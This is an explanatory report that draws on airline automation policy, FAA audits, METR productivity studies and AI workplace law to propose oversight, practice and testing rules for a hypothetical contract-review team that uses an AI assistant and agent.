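The hypothetical team could base its rule on two roles. The handler works with the assistant and the agent, and the checker reads independently. The numbers are starting points.

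- Every contract has one handler, who is responsible for it until it is filed, including while the agent is working. A handler who goes on leave or takes on other urgent work passes the contract to a named colleague, who accepts it.
- A contract also needs a checker if it is above the value limit or of a type that is new to the team. The checker has passed the unaided test for that type and has written none of the prompts or wording.
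- The handler tells the checker what the deal is for, which terms the company has approved, which version is current and what the agent has already sent. The handler does not pass on the assistant's flags.
- Before looking at any flags, the checker finds the clauses that answer a few questions. What is the most each side could have to pay? How can the company end the contract? Who owns what the supplier makes? Do these answers match the approved terms?
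- A checker who finds a problem names the clause and the approved term it conflicts with. If the handler doesn't fix it or give a reason, the checker proposes new wording. If there is still no answer, the checker blocks sending and takes over the contract.
- Nobody reads more than six contracts a day, and a second reading counts as one. The next contract waits or goes to someone else.
- The second AI runs after the people have finished. Its agreement does not replace a reading.

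The questions in the fourth item are reasonableness checks. A handler without a checker should answer them too, and they would probably have exposed the hidden limit in the supplier's contract. To state the most the supplier could have to pay and point to the clause that sets it, a reviewer must look beyond the two flagged clauses. A liability clause that names no figure is itself suspicious, since supply contracts commonly contain one. When time is short, the conservative choice is to restore the company's standard clause rather than repair an unfamiliar one.

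The challenge rule needs to change for contract teams because lawyers can disagree in good faith. Both pilots can see whether the aircraft has returned to its path, but a contract handler may answer a challenge with a reason that the checker finds weak. If the handler gives a reason, the checker should not take over, and a third reviewer should decide. If the handler doesn't answer, the checker can still take over. The company also has to tell newer staff that they may challenge a senior handler, even though they can't yet act as the only checker.

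The team should rotate the checking so that nobody does it all day, and record how often checkers change something. If a month passes with no changes, the handlers may have done excellent work, or the checkers may have stopped reading. Planting a few errors in the next month's contracts would help the team find out which.

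## How office tasks and feedback differ from flying

Airlines can write exact rules for monitoring automation, switching to a lower level of it and practicing manual flying because a flight has a known path, its instruments show errors quickly, and the automation seldom changes how it behaves. Much office work lacks these conditions, but people can pause most of it, which they cannot do with a flight.

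### Agreeing on the right answer

Before takeoff a crew know where they are going, and the heights and speeds they need are numbers both pilots can read. The call "One dot high" works because the pilots already agree on where the aircraft should be. Aircraft also fly a fairly small set of manoeuvres, such as climbs, turns, approaches and go-arounds, so an airline can rehearse all the normal ones in a simulator.

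Even in programming, which has more exact tests than most office work, work that passes the tests can still be unacceptable to the people who review it. A March 2026 study listed in METR's *Notes* found that the people who maintain the software would have rejected about half of the code changes by recent AI agents that passed a benchmark's automatic tests.

Contracts have no automatic test. The invented company can create part of a path by writing down the terms it accepts, such as supplier liability of at least twice the price. A reviewer can then check that term as a pilot checks an altitude. But the list covers only what somebody foresaw, so it would not help with an odd clause in the laboratory lease. For such clauses, a rule can require a second opinion and a written reason, but it can't set an acceptable amount of deviation.

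### Errors that surface late

When an aircraft leaves its path, the instruments show it within seconds. The crew may still miss it, as the Asiana pilots did when their speed fell at San Francisco.

*The role of developer skills in agentic coding* (2025), from a series by the software consultancy Thoughtworks, sorts AI's programming mistakes by how far their effects spread. The wider the effects, the longer the mistakes stay hidden. Some stop the code from working, and the programmer sees them immediately. Others hold up colleagues later in the same round of work, for example when the AI gives a program more memory without checking why it needs so much. Others make the code harder to change, and a team may not notice them for weeks or months. The writer's 20 years of experience mattered most for this last group. The article describes the tools of early 2025, so newer tools may avoid some of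 these mistakes.

Larger datasets also show problems appearing after the code is written. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-written software, cites records from 22,000 developers in which individual gains persisted, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per change grew several times faster. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms and found that after firms adopted AI agents, reviews took longer and more changes needed revision. Reviewers caught the problems behind those revisions, while the incidents in the developer records came from problems that reviewers missed.

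A bad contract clause can stay hidden for much longer. The liability limit that the hypothetical reviewer missed will matter only if the supplier causes a loss, which may never happen. Suppose one bad clause in 50 ever leads to a dispute. If the team misses 100 bad clauses in a year, it should expect two disputes, perhaps years later. If an update to the assistant doubled the number of missed clauses, the team should expect four. But it would have about a 14 per cent chance of seeing four or more even without the update, so four disputes would not be enough to show that the assistant had become worse.

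An office that waited for its own accidents would therefore learn too slowly. It has to look for errors, either by planting some to see whether people catch them or by rereading a sample of finished work.

### Feeling faster and being slower

Programmers find out quickly whether their code runs, but they can still be wrong about whether AI saves them time. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, describe how METR ran the trial in which programmers took longer with AI and thought they had been faster. The 16 programmers had worked on their projects for five years on average. They listed real tasks, averaging two hours, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use it. The researchers measured:

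S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1

The programmers forecast that AI would reduce the time they needed by 24 per cent, but the measured result was an increase of 19 per cent, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent. Specialists in economics and machine learning had forecast reductions of 39 and 38 per cent, respectively.

A pilot can see the planned and actual paths together, but a programmer does each task only once, with or without AI, and never sees how long it would have taken the other way. That may be why the mistaken impression lasted. The programmers were working on large projects they knew well, and Becker and colleagues warn that the result doesn't show that AI is useless elsewhere or predict how later models will perform.

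People can also underestimate the benefit. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) contrasts METR's result with a trial of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Developers finished a small standard task 56 per cent faster with Copilot, but estimated their gain at about 35 per cent.

METR started a second experiment with newer tools in August 2025. METR (2026) reported in February that ten developers from the first trial now took 18 per cent less time with AI (confidence interval −38 to +9 per cent), and 47 new developers took 4 per cent less (−15 to +9 per cent). Both intervals include zero, so either group might have gained nothing.

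METR considers even these figures unreliable, mainly because some developers and tasks were missing from the study. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and 30 to 50 per cent of those surveyed held back tasks they did not want to do unaided. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and developers who ran several agents at once struggled to say how long a task had taken. METR thinks AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence of the size of the increase.

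The developers seemed to have some idea of where AI helps. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside analysis, estimated a 6 per cent speedup overall and 12 per cent on tasks that developers had predicted AI would shorten substantially.

Some developers are reluctant to work without AI. One compared it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Office staff may resist a rule requiring a minimum amount of unaided work for the same reason, even if they have lost no skill.

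METR (2026) has since surveyed 349 technical workers. The median worker claimed AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question, and three times as fast. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, claimed the smallest gains in value. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could see public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

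In November 2026, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* described a pilot experiment that compared two Anthropic models. Participants had eight hours to make a program run faster. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, took about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Every participant had AI, so the pilot can't show how much either model helps compared with working without AI.

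People also underestimate how often they turn to AI. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants said they would use AI on 33 per cent of simple tasks, such as adding 27 and 56, but people who had the option used it on 47 per cent. The researchers found no evidence that using AI saved time, and those who worked without AI reported less mental effort.

An employer should therefore test whether an assistant helps rather than rely on staff impressions. The hypothetical contract team could choose 60 routine contracts and toss a coin for each to decide whether to review it with or without the assistant. It would record the hours spent and the planted errors that reviewers found. The team should choose all the contracts before the toss, so that nobody leaves out those they would not want to review without the assistant.

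### Models that change every few months

An airline can expect the autopilot's modes to work the same way next year. Crews get new navigation data every 28 days, but manufacturers need a regulator's approval to change the system itself. A change can still do great harm if pilots do not know about it. Boeing added a function to the 737 MAX that could push the nose down, and left it out of the pilots' manual. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, after the function acted on bad sensor data.

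AI companies replace their models much faster. TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026), a calendar on a how-to site for system administrators, lists nine retirement dates for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models between 30 November 2026 and 1 April 2027. OpenAI gave six months' notice that other companies' software could not use GPT-5, a model from August 2025, after 11 December 2026, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026). Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice in its *Model deprecations*.

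A model can also change without any action by the office. From 1 December 2026, Google automatically sends requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash, a newer model from a different product line, according to TecAdmin's *Gemini 2.5 Pro & Flash Shutdown on 1 Dec 2026* (2026). An AI contract assistant built on the old model would keep working, but its answers could change.

Users who have learned what a model does well may find that its replacement behaves differently. OpenAI set 23 December 2026 as the date for removing GPT-5.6 from ChatGPT. TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model's demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (2026) quotes users who thought the newer models were worse at nuance and summarised too much. A newer model may be better on average but worse at a task an office relies on.

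The invented company can't retrain twelve people thoroughly for every new model. It can teach them things that stay useful when the model changes, such as how to read a contract, which terms the company accepts and how to stop the agent. Knowledge of how one model behaves, such as "it never misses a payment date", is valid only for that model.

The team also has to rebuild its confidence in the assistant when the model changes. It should run its planted-error test on the new model before the switch, and Anthropic likewise advises testing replacements well before the old model's retirement date. Until the new model passes, reviewers would list the risks in every contract before seeing any flags, as they do for an unfamiliar type of contract. The company probably buys its assistant from a supplier that chooses the model, so their agreement should require the supplier to give notice of a change.

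The team could also run an open model on its own server, and TecAdmin points out that nobody can retire a model run this way. That would give the team something like an airline's stability, but it would keep the model's faults while other models improved.

### Work that can wait

A crew can't stop an aircraft in the air to find out what has gone wrong. Somebody on board has to land it before the fuel runs out, so every airline pilot needs to know how. Office workers can usually leave a contract until tomorrow or pass it to someone in another building, so fewer of them need to know how to handle it, provided everyone knows who they are.

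Even if any one contract can be delayed, the team may not be able to delay all of them at once. Suppose the hypothetical team receives 95 contracts a day and can handle 105 with the assistant. If the assistant fails for a week and the team waits for it, 475 contracts pile up. Once the assistant is back, the team can clear only ten extra contracts a day, so catching up takes almost ten weeks. For each type of work, the company should record how long one item can wait and how long the whole team could stop.

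Some office work can't wait, such as an offer that expires at midnight or a court filing due that day. For that work, airline-style rules on reserves and takeover make sense.

### Skills that people can give up

A company should not pay to preserve every skill that a machine takes over. In *Will AI Coding Assistants "Deskill" Us?* (January 2026), Smith sets out the argument from the history of programming. Better compilers, which translate code into machine instructions, let programmers forget how to write those instructions by hand, and libraries let them forget how to write basic algorithms. On this view, AI-written code is another layer of abstraction, and programmers will spend more time on design and security instead.

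Calculators made it unnecessary to do long division by hand, so requiring office staff to practise it every quarter would waste their time. Airlines similarly stopped navigating by the stars once onboard instruments could do the job.

Rapid improvement in AI strengthens the argument. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the central estimate in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is that Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks at nearly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. If this pace continued, a company might spend this year preserving a skill that nobody needed two years later.

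A human fallback could also be worse than the machine. If an assistant catches 99 per cent of faults and a reviewer who catches 80 per cent makes the final decision on every clause, the review gets worse. Some reviewers would not realise they were making it worse. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites a study of 249 people in which those who overestimated their own competence tended to reject AI advice they should have accepted.

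AI may be improving more slowly at ordinary work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a commentary of November 2026, argues that benchmarks favour tasks a computer can mark right or wrong. He says that, in OpenAI's internal data, the length of real tasks its AI completes 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than popular forecasts imply. METR gives a similar warning about its own estimate, which comes from tasks that are easy to verify, unlike contract review.

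### Judging work and doing it

Smith's main reply to the comparison with compilers is that a compiler always produces the same output from the same code, while AI output varies. AI-written code can also pass its tests and still break a rule that the whole system depends on. But predictability is only part of why people trust a tool. They could safely use a calculator that made one random error in a million sums. They trust compilers because errors are rare and the finished program is easy to test, and AI may reach that point for some tasks.

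Where tests are not enough, someone has to recognise a bad result. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) cites a case in which a physicist supervising an AI coding agent found an invalid physical calculation even though the numerical tests had passed. The physicist needed to know physics but perhaps not how to write the program, so judging a result can require a narrower set of skills than producing it.

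This distinction means the hypothetical contract team could let some of its drafting skill fade, because a reviewer can tell whether a replacement clause means what the company wants without being able to write it as neatly. But the reviewer has to do the whole review to notice a missing waiver. Reading the assistant's explanation is a poor substitute because, as *Beyond the Steeper Curve* points out, people find it hard to tell whether they have understood an explanation or only read a fluent one.

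An employer can test whether the skill is worth keeping by planting errors and comparing the assistant alone with reviewers using it. Under Gan and Gan's rule for independent evidence, a reviewer who catches 80 per cent of errors and has a 10 per cent false-alarm rate could at best improve a 99 per cent accurate assistant to about 99.8 per cent, cutting missed errors from ten in a thousand to about two.

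If reviewers make no measurable improvement, or make the result worse, the company should stop asking them to overrule the assistant on that task. It should repeat the test when the model changes, since the result applies only to the model tested. It still needs someone who can write the test and judge which planted errors really are errors. A company might manage with far fewer experts, but it would need a few of its own or a reliable outside source.

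The case for keeping a skill is weakest when people can easily check the work without it. Anyone can see whether a payment schedule adds up to the agreed price, no matter if a person or an AI drew it up.

### Sorting tasks

An employer can decide which airline rules a task needs by asking three questions about it:

- If the AI gets the task wrong, will someone notice before the mistake does harm?
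- Can the task wait until the AI is working properly or a qualified person is free?
- Could someone on duty do the task today without AI, to the standard the company needs?

For the invented contract team, the answers might lead to these rules:

| Noticed in time? | Can wait? | Someone can do it? | Rule | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Let the AI do it, with no practice floor | Collecting earlier versions of a contract |
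| Yes | Yes | No | Accept the dependence and wait if the AI fails | Repairing the weekly workload chart |
| Yes | No | Yes | Rehearse taking over against the clock | Uploading a contract on the last day to a site that confirms receipt |
| Yes | No | No | Arrange an outside expert or a second tool beforehand | Repairing a payment schedule an hour before signing |
| No | Yes | Yes | Set a practice floor, plant errors and have a person read everything | Finding the risks in a routine supply contract |
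| No | Yes | No | Hold the work for someone qualified, and train someone | Finding the risks in the first laboratory lease |
| No | No | Yes | A qualified person does it first, and the AI checks afterwards | A valuable supply contract due tomorrow |
| No | No | No | Keep the AI out of the decision, and get outside help or refuse | An urgent contract under foreign law that nobody on the team knows |

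The first question is whether someone would find the mistake before it did harm. If a contract goes to the wrong company, someone may notice within five minutes, but the other company already has it, so the answer is no. Having a review step isn't enough for a yes, as the invented supplier's contract showed.

To answer the third question, the team needs to test people on that type of work without AI, since METR's programmers misjudged even their own speed. If the seniors who know supply contracts later resign, or go years without reading one alone, routine supply contracts will need the same rule as the laboratory lease. The team should ask the questions again whenever a senior leaves or the model changes.

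The method has not been tested in a trial. The team could start with contracts that have already gone wrong, answer the questions as it would have before anyone noticed the mistake, and check whether following the rule in the table would have caught it.

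## Training checks, safety data and law

If the manager who wrote the contract team's rules on unaided practice and second readings can also suspend them, the rules may lapse in a busy week. Airlines face similar pressure, but the FAA decides who may fly, approves pilots' training and requires regular tests. The law is less specific about the automation policy itself, and in 2016 government auditors found that the FAA did not know how often pilots used some of the skills such a policy should protect. Similarly, several laws on AI at work require a competent person to oversee an AI system but do not specify how to test that competence.

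### What gives an airline's rules force

A US airline pilot needs an FAA licence and must keep passing tests to go on flying passengers. Federal regulations require a captain to have passed a proficiency check, a graded test usually held in a simulator, within the past 12 months. Within the past six months, the captain must also have passed another check or completed approved simulator training. Airlines can follow a different schedule if the FAA approves it. The examiner is often a pilot at the same airline whom the FAA has authorised. A pilot who fails can't carry passengers until they pass.

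The airline must also keep an operations manual and get the FAA's approval for its training programme. The FAA only recommends having an automation policy, but the policy usually goes in the manual, so the airline can discipline a pilot who ignores it.

Proficiency checks sample a pilot's work once or twice a year. Many airlines also analyse the data their aircraft record on ordinary flights, looking for patterns such as approaches flown too fast. The FAA calls this Flight Operational Quality Assurance. If it has approved an airline's programme, it may not use the data to punish the airline or its pilots, except for criminal or deliberate acts. Airlines usually let only a few people connect a flight with the crew's names, often including a union pilot who can call the crew and ask what happened.

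Flight data can show that an aircraft was 20 knots too fast, but not that both pilots had misread an automation mode. Pilots can report such mistakes through an Aviation Safety Action Program. A committee that includes the airline, the FAA and usually the union reviews the reports, and it normally responds with training or a better procedure instead of a penalty. The program does not protect pilots who break rules deliberately. NASA has also run a national reporting system since 1976 and removes names from the reports. If the FAA finds an unintentional violation, it generally waives the penalty for a pilot who reported it to NASA within ten days.

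The FAA's promises cover only its own penalties. Pilots also need protection from their employer, which is why IATA asks airlines to monitor manual flying without punishing anyone. In 2008, American Airlines' reporting programme for pilots lapsed when the airline and the pilots' union couldn't agree on protection from discipline.

| Part of the system | Does US law require it? |
|---|---|
| Pilot licence | Yes |
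| Regular proficiency checks | Yes |
| Training programme approved by the FAA | Yes |
| Monitoring by the pilot who is not flying | Yes, but without a separate test of monitoring |
| Automation policy | No, the FAA recommends one |
| Manual flight on ordinary flights | No, the FAA encourages it |
| Flight-data monitoring | No, although European rules require it for large aircraft |
| Protected reporting | No, airlines join voluntarily |

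### The 2016 audit

For *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), the Department of Transportation's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, visited nine airlines chosen at random from 81. The office found that the FAA set some direct limits on automation, such as barring pilots from using the autopilot below 500 feet after takeoff without specific permission. But the FAA had no process for ensuring that pilots could both monitor automation and still fly by hand.

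The auditors reviewed 19 of the airlines' initial simulator training plans, and only five mentioned pilot monitoring. Some of the others may have covered it under another name. Eight of the nine airlines also covered it in general classes on cockpit teamwork, but the auditors did not accept these as a substitute. They cited an industry report that found such classes offer little help with dividing attention between competing tasks. FAA inspectors said they did not know how to assess monitoring beyond listening for the required callouts. An earlier NTSB study had found monitoring errors in 31 of 37 major airline accidents involving the flight crew.

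The FAA knew just as little about manual flying. Senior officials estimated that pilots used automated systems 90 per cent of the time, but no industry-wide analysis supported the figure. Only two of the nine airlines had analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot on daily flights, and none of the training programmes stated how much time pilots had to spend flying by hand.

Two of the nine airlines discouraged manual flying in normal conditions. One told its pilots to "fly the aircraft with the highest level of automation" and to hand-fly only in "low-threat" environments. Its senior managers told the auditors that their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in such environments. The policy resembled the FAA's advice but allowed almost no practice at manual flying. An office could make the same mistake by allowing work without AI only when the team is quiet, if the team is always busy.

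The rules also allowed pilots to use the autopilot for many exercises in graded checks, so passing did not prove that a pilot could manage without it. A pilot authorised to conduct evaluations for the FAA said that most pilots "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can" during a check, to reduce the chance of error.

Asking pilots about their habits would not have been enough either. The auditors cited a study of 30 experienced airline pilots, 80 per cent of whom said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet. On basic instruments, the 30 pilots averaged between 2.4 and 3.2 out of 5, depending on the manoeuvre, below the FAA's standard of 4. The study attributed the low scores partly to declining skill, but the auditors' summary does not mention an earlier test of the same pilots, which would be needed to show a decline.

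The audit showed that the FAA lacked basic information, a finding that didn't require a large sample. But nine airlines are too few for a national estimate, and counting the plans that mention monitoring doesn't measure how well pilots monitor.

### What the FAA has done since

The auditors recommended that the FAA define measures of monitoring skill, because experts believe that pilots concentrate on what examiners test. The FAA refused to base training on such measures but agreed to define the monitoring pilot's duties, and it published guidance on them in January 2017.

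The largest change came through a rule that the FAA had issued before the audit. Since 2019 the rule has required airlines to give pilots simulator training in six areas of manual flying, including flying a departure and an arrival by hand, recovering from a stall, and coping with unreliable airspeed, the failure the crew of Air France Flight 447 faced. This requirement is law, and the FAA trained its inspectors to judge whether airlines' programmes met it.

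For *FAA Has Opportunities To Better Inform International Pilot Training for Boeing Aircraft* (2022), the Department of Transportation OIG surveyed 50 national aviation authorities. Of the 29 that replied, 22 said they required airlines to have an automation policy. The FAA also indicated that it required one, but the auditors found that it did not. Other authorities may also have overstated their requirements.

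Requiring airlines to have an automation policy doesn't ensure that the policy protects manual flying skills. All 11 authorities that replied from the European and North Atlantic region said they required a policy, but only four said they encouraged pilots to practise manual flying on ordinary flights. Across all regions, 15 of the 29 authorities said they encouraged this.

The auditors recommended that the FAA publish guidance on automation policies and then check that airlines' policies, procedures and training were consistent with it. The FAA agreed. Its circular on flightpath management, which appeared four months later, provided guidance, but publication alone did not establish whether airlines' policies were consistent with it. The FAA also cannot learn from the circular or the training rule how often pilots fly by hand with passengers on board.

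### The EU AI Act after the 2026 changes

The EU AI Act applies directly to employers that use AI ("deployers") as well as to companies that develop AI systems ("providers"). *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act with effect from 27 July 2026.

The amendment weakened Article 4, which covers AI literacy and applies to ordinary workplace tools as well as high-risk ones. Employers previously had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that staff had sufficient AI literacy. They must now take measures to support its development, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. EU lawmakers said the stricter duty did not suit every company and burdened smaller ones in particular.

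The duty is still binding, although the Council, which represents the member states, had wanted a purely voluntary version. A&O Shearman's *Digital omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing, calls it an "obligation of means", so an employer must make an effort but does not have to achieve a particular result. Summaries of the article differ, so employers should read the article itself. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes a duty to support "a sufficient level" of literacy, but the adopted article does not contain that phrase.

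AI literacy also isn't the same as skill in the job. The Act defines it in terms of using AI systems in an informed way and being aware of their opportunities and risks, so a reviewer could understand how language models go wrong and still be unable to interpret a lease.

Articles 14 and 26 are more demanding, but they apply only to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively and stay aware of automation bias. The rule that comes closest to requiring a second pilot covers some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work.

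European Commission's *Article 26* sets out what deployers must do:

- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
- suspend the system and inform the provider and the authorities if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may create a risk of the kind the Act defines;
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, if the logs are under their control;
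- tell workers and their representatives before using such a system on them.

The suspension duty works like a step-down rule. The Omnibus left the text of both articles unchanged but delayed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including recruitment and the evaluation of workers, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

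Gan and Gan point out that the Act does not specify how overseers stay competent while AI does the routine work, or how to verify that they could manage if part of the system failed. An employer could therefore appoint someone who was well qualified in 2027 but has not done the job unaided since. A regulator might object, but the Act sets no recurring test comparable to a pilot's proficiency check.

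If the invented company operates in the EU, its contract assistant is probably not high-risk, so of these three articles only Article 4 would apply. But if the company used AI to rank the twelve reviewers by analysing their work records, Article 26 would probably apply to that system, because the Act's high-risk list includes AI that monitors and evaluates workers.

### Duties of lawyers

Lawyers' professional duties of competence long predate AI. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, explains how those duties apply to generative AI. The opinion is advisory because each state sets its own rules for lawyers, usually based on the association's model rules.

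According to the opinion, lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what a tool can and cannot do, but they needn't be experts. How much of its output they must check depends on the tool and the task. Law firm managers must set clear policies on AI use, and supervisors must make reasonable efforts to ensure that lawyers and other staff comply. In the contract team, this could make a supervising lawyer responsible for reviewers who are not lawyers.

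The opinion does not advise lawyers to keep up their ability to work without AI, and it suggests that they may eventually have to use AI to do some tasks competently. That is reasonable if the tools become much better than people, but it gives firms no reason to require a minimum amount of practice without AI.

Courts enforce the duty to check more directly. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 because they filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented and defended the citations when questioned. The judge said that lawyers may use reliable AI tools but are responsible for the accuracy of their filings. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry. Other courts have since punished lawyers for similar filings.

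A fine punishes a lawyer for one bad document but does not test whether the lawyer could have written a good one. Courts can also catch invented cases fairly easily, because an opponent will look them up. But no judge reads an ordinary supply contract before the parties sign it, so the missed liability limit in the hypothetical example would bring no sanction.

### State laws on AI at work

US state laws on workplace AI mostly protect the people an employer makes decisions about. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect on hiring, promotion, discipline and other employment decisions. Employers there must also notify workers when they use AI for such decisions. The law does not set a standard for how skilled the person using the AI must be.

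California's privacy regulations impose extra duties on businesses that let automated technology replace human judgement in significant decisions, including hiring and dismissal. Businesses already using it this way have until 1 January 2027 to comply. A person's involvement counts only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it alongside other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision, so a manager merely clicking "approve" would not be enough.

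| Rule | What it requires about competence | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 4 | Measures to support staff's AI literacy | A required level, and skill in the job itself |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | A design that people can oversee | Whether the people assigned are able to do so |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Competent, trained overseers with authority and support | How to test or maintain their competence |
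| Formal Opinion 512 | Understanding of the tool, and checking suited to the task | The ability to work without AI |
| Rule 11 | Reasonable inquiry before signing a court filing | Work that never reaches a court |
| Illinois law | Nothing | The competence of whoever uses the AI |
| California privacy rules | A reviewer who can interpret the output and change the decision | Regular tests and practice |

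None of these rules would stop the contract team from adopting a practice floor, and none would make it do so.

### Targets for AI use

Some employers push staff to use AI more. In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, published a memo telling staff he expected everyone to use AI effectively. Shopify would add questions about AI use to performance reviews, and teams asking for more people or resources would first have to show why AI could not do the work. Later that year Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said the company had dismissed some engineers who, without a good reason, had not signed up for its AI coding tools by a deadline.

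A company may have good reasons to push AI use, since people who never try a tool can't judge it. But a target for use conflicts with a practice floor. Suppose the invented company records how often each reviewer turns the assistant off. A senior who meets a practice floor of nine unaided contract reviews a quarter also lowers her score for AI use. If her pay depends on the score, she will probably turn the assistant on.

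The same records can improve safety. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, records showed a rise in approvals without comment that nobody could have measured by asking reviewers whether they were careful. Managers could also have used the records to blame the reviewers who commented least, but reviewers who expect blame will learn to comment on everything.

Article 26 of the EU's rules sets how long a deployer must keep logs, but not whether it may discipline an overseer because of what they contain. Data-protection and employment law may limit such discipline, and so can a written promise by the company.

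The contract team could avoid the conflict by setting targets for results, such as errors caught and turnaround time, and by leaving the amount of AI use out of pay and performance reviews. If head office insists on a usage target, contracts done without AI to meet the practice floor should count towards it.

### What the contract team can build for itself

The invented company can't issue licences, but it can control who gets which work. Its contract system could assign each type of contract only to reviewers who have passed the unaided test for that type. Someone outside the team, such as the compliance officer, would maintain the list of who has passed. A manager in a hurry would have to ask for an exception, and the system would record it.

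Reviewers would retake the test every six months. An administrator would switch off the assistant for the whole test, so that reviewers could not use it the way pilots use the autopilot in graded checks. The test would have 20 contracts, ten of them with a planted error, and would take nearly five hours at the pace of the law students in Worledge and colleagues' audit.

A test this short will misjudge some people. If the pass mark is catching seven errors out of ten, a reviewer who normally catches 80 per cent would still fail about 12 per cent of the time, so in a team of eight such seniors, about one would fail each round by chance. A reviewer who normally catches only half would pass about 17 per cent of the time. Dismissing someone over a single result would therefore be unfair, and failing should instead lead to feedback and a second test on different contracts, with a colleague checking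 the reviewer's work in the meantime.

The company could use the agent's record of which permissions were on for each contract as its version of flight-data monitoring. This would show how many contracts each reviewer handled unaided. The FAA could not give its auditors a comparable figure for pilots. The compliance officer would see the reviewers' names, and the manager would see team totals.

Hiding names protects people less in a team of twelve than at an airline with thousands of pilots. If only one reviewer handles leases, a total for leases identifies her. The company therefore has to restrict what it does with the data as well as who sees it. The rule might read:

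- The company uses review records and test results to plan training, change procedures and decide who may review which contracts. It does not use them to set pay or to discipline anyone.
- A reviewer who reports their own mistake within ten days of noticing it faces no penalty for it.
- The promise does not cover deliberate violations, such as knowingly putting client data into a forbidden tool, or attempts to hide a mistake.
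- The compliance officer replies to every report and tells the team what changed because of it.

Suppose a reviewer realises a month later that she approved the contract without reading the definition that limited the supplier's liability. Few bad clauses lead to a dispute, so if she stayed silent, probably no one would find out. If she reports it, the company can check its other contracts with that supplier and try to renegotiate.

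The company's policy also needs an inspector from outside the team. Once a year an internal auditor, or a law firm if there is none, could ask questions like those from 2016. How many contracts did each reviewer complete unaided? How often did someone waive the practice floor, and who approved it? Does the training plan include teaching people how to check AI output, or only state that they must? If the policy allows unaided work only under certain conditions, how often did those conditions occur? The inspector should take the answers from the records and report to someone above the team's manager.

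An outside inspector still lacks the FAA's power to ground an airline. The company's board could provide some of that power by banning contracts above a set value from going out until someone who has passed the current test has read all of them. A customer could require the same in its agreement with the company, so that someone the company does not control could enforce the rule.
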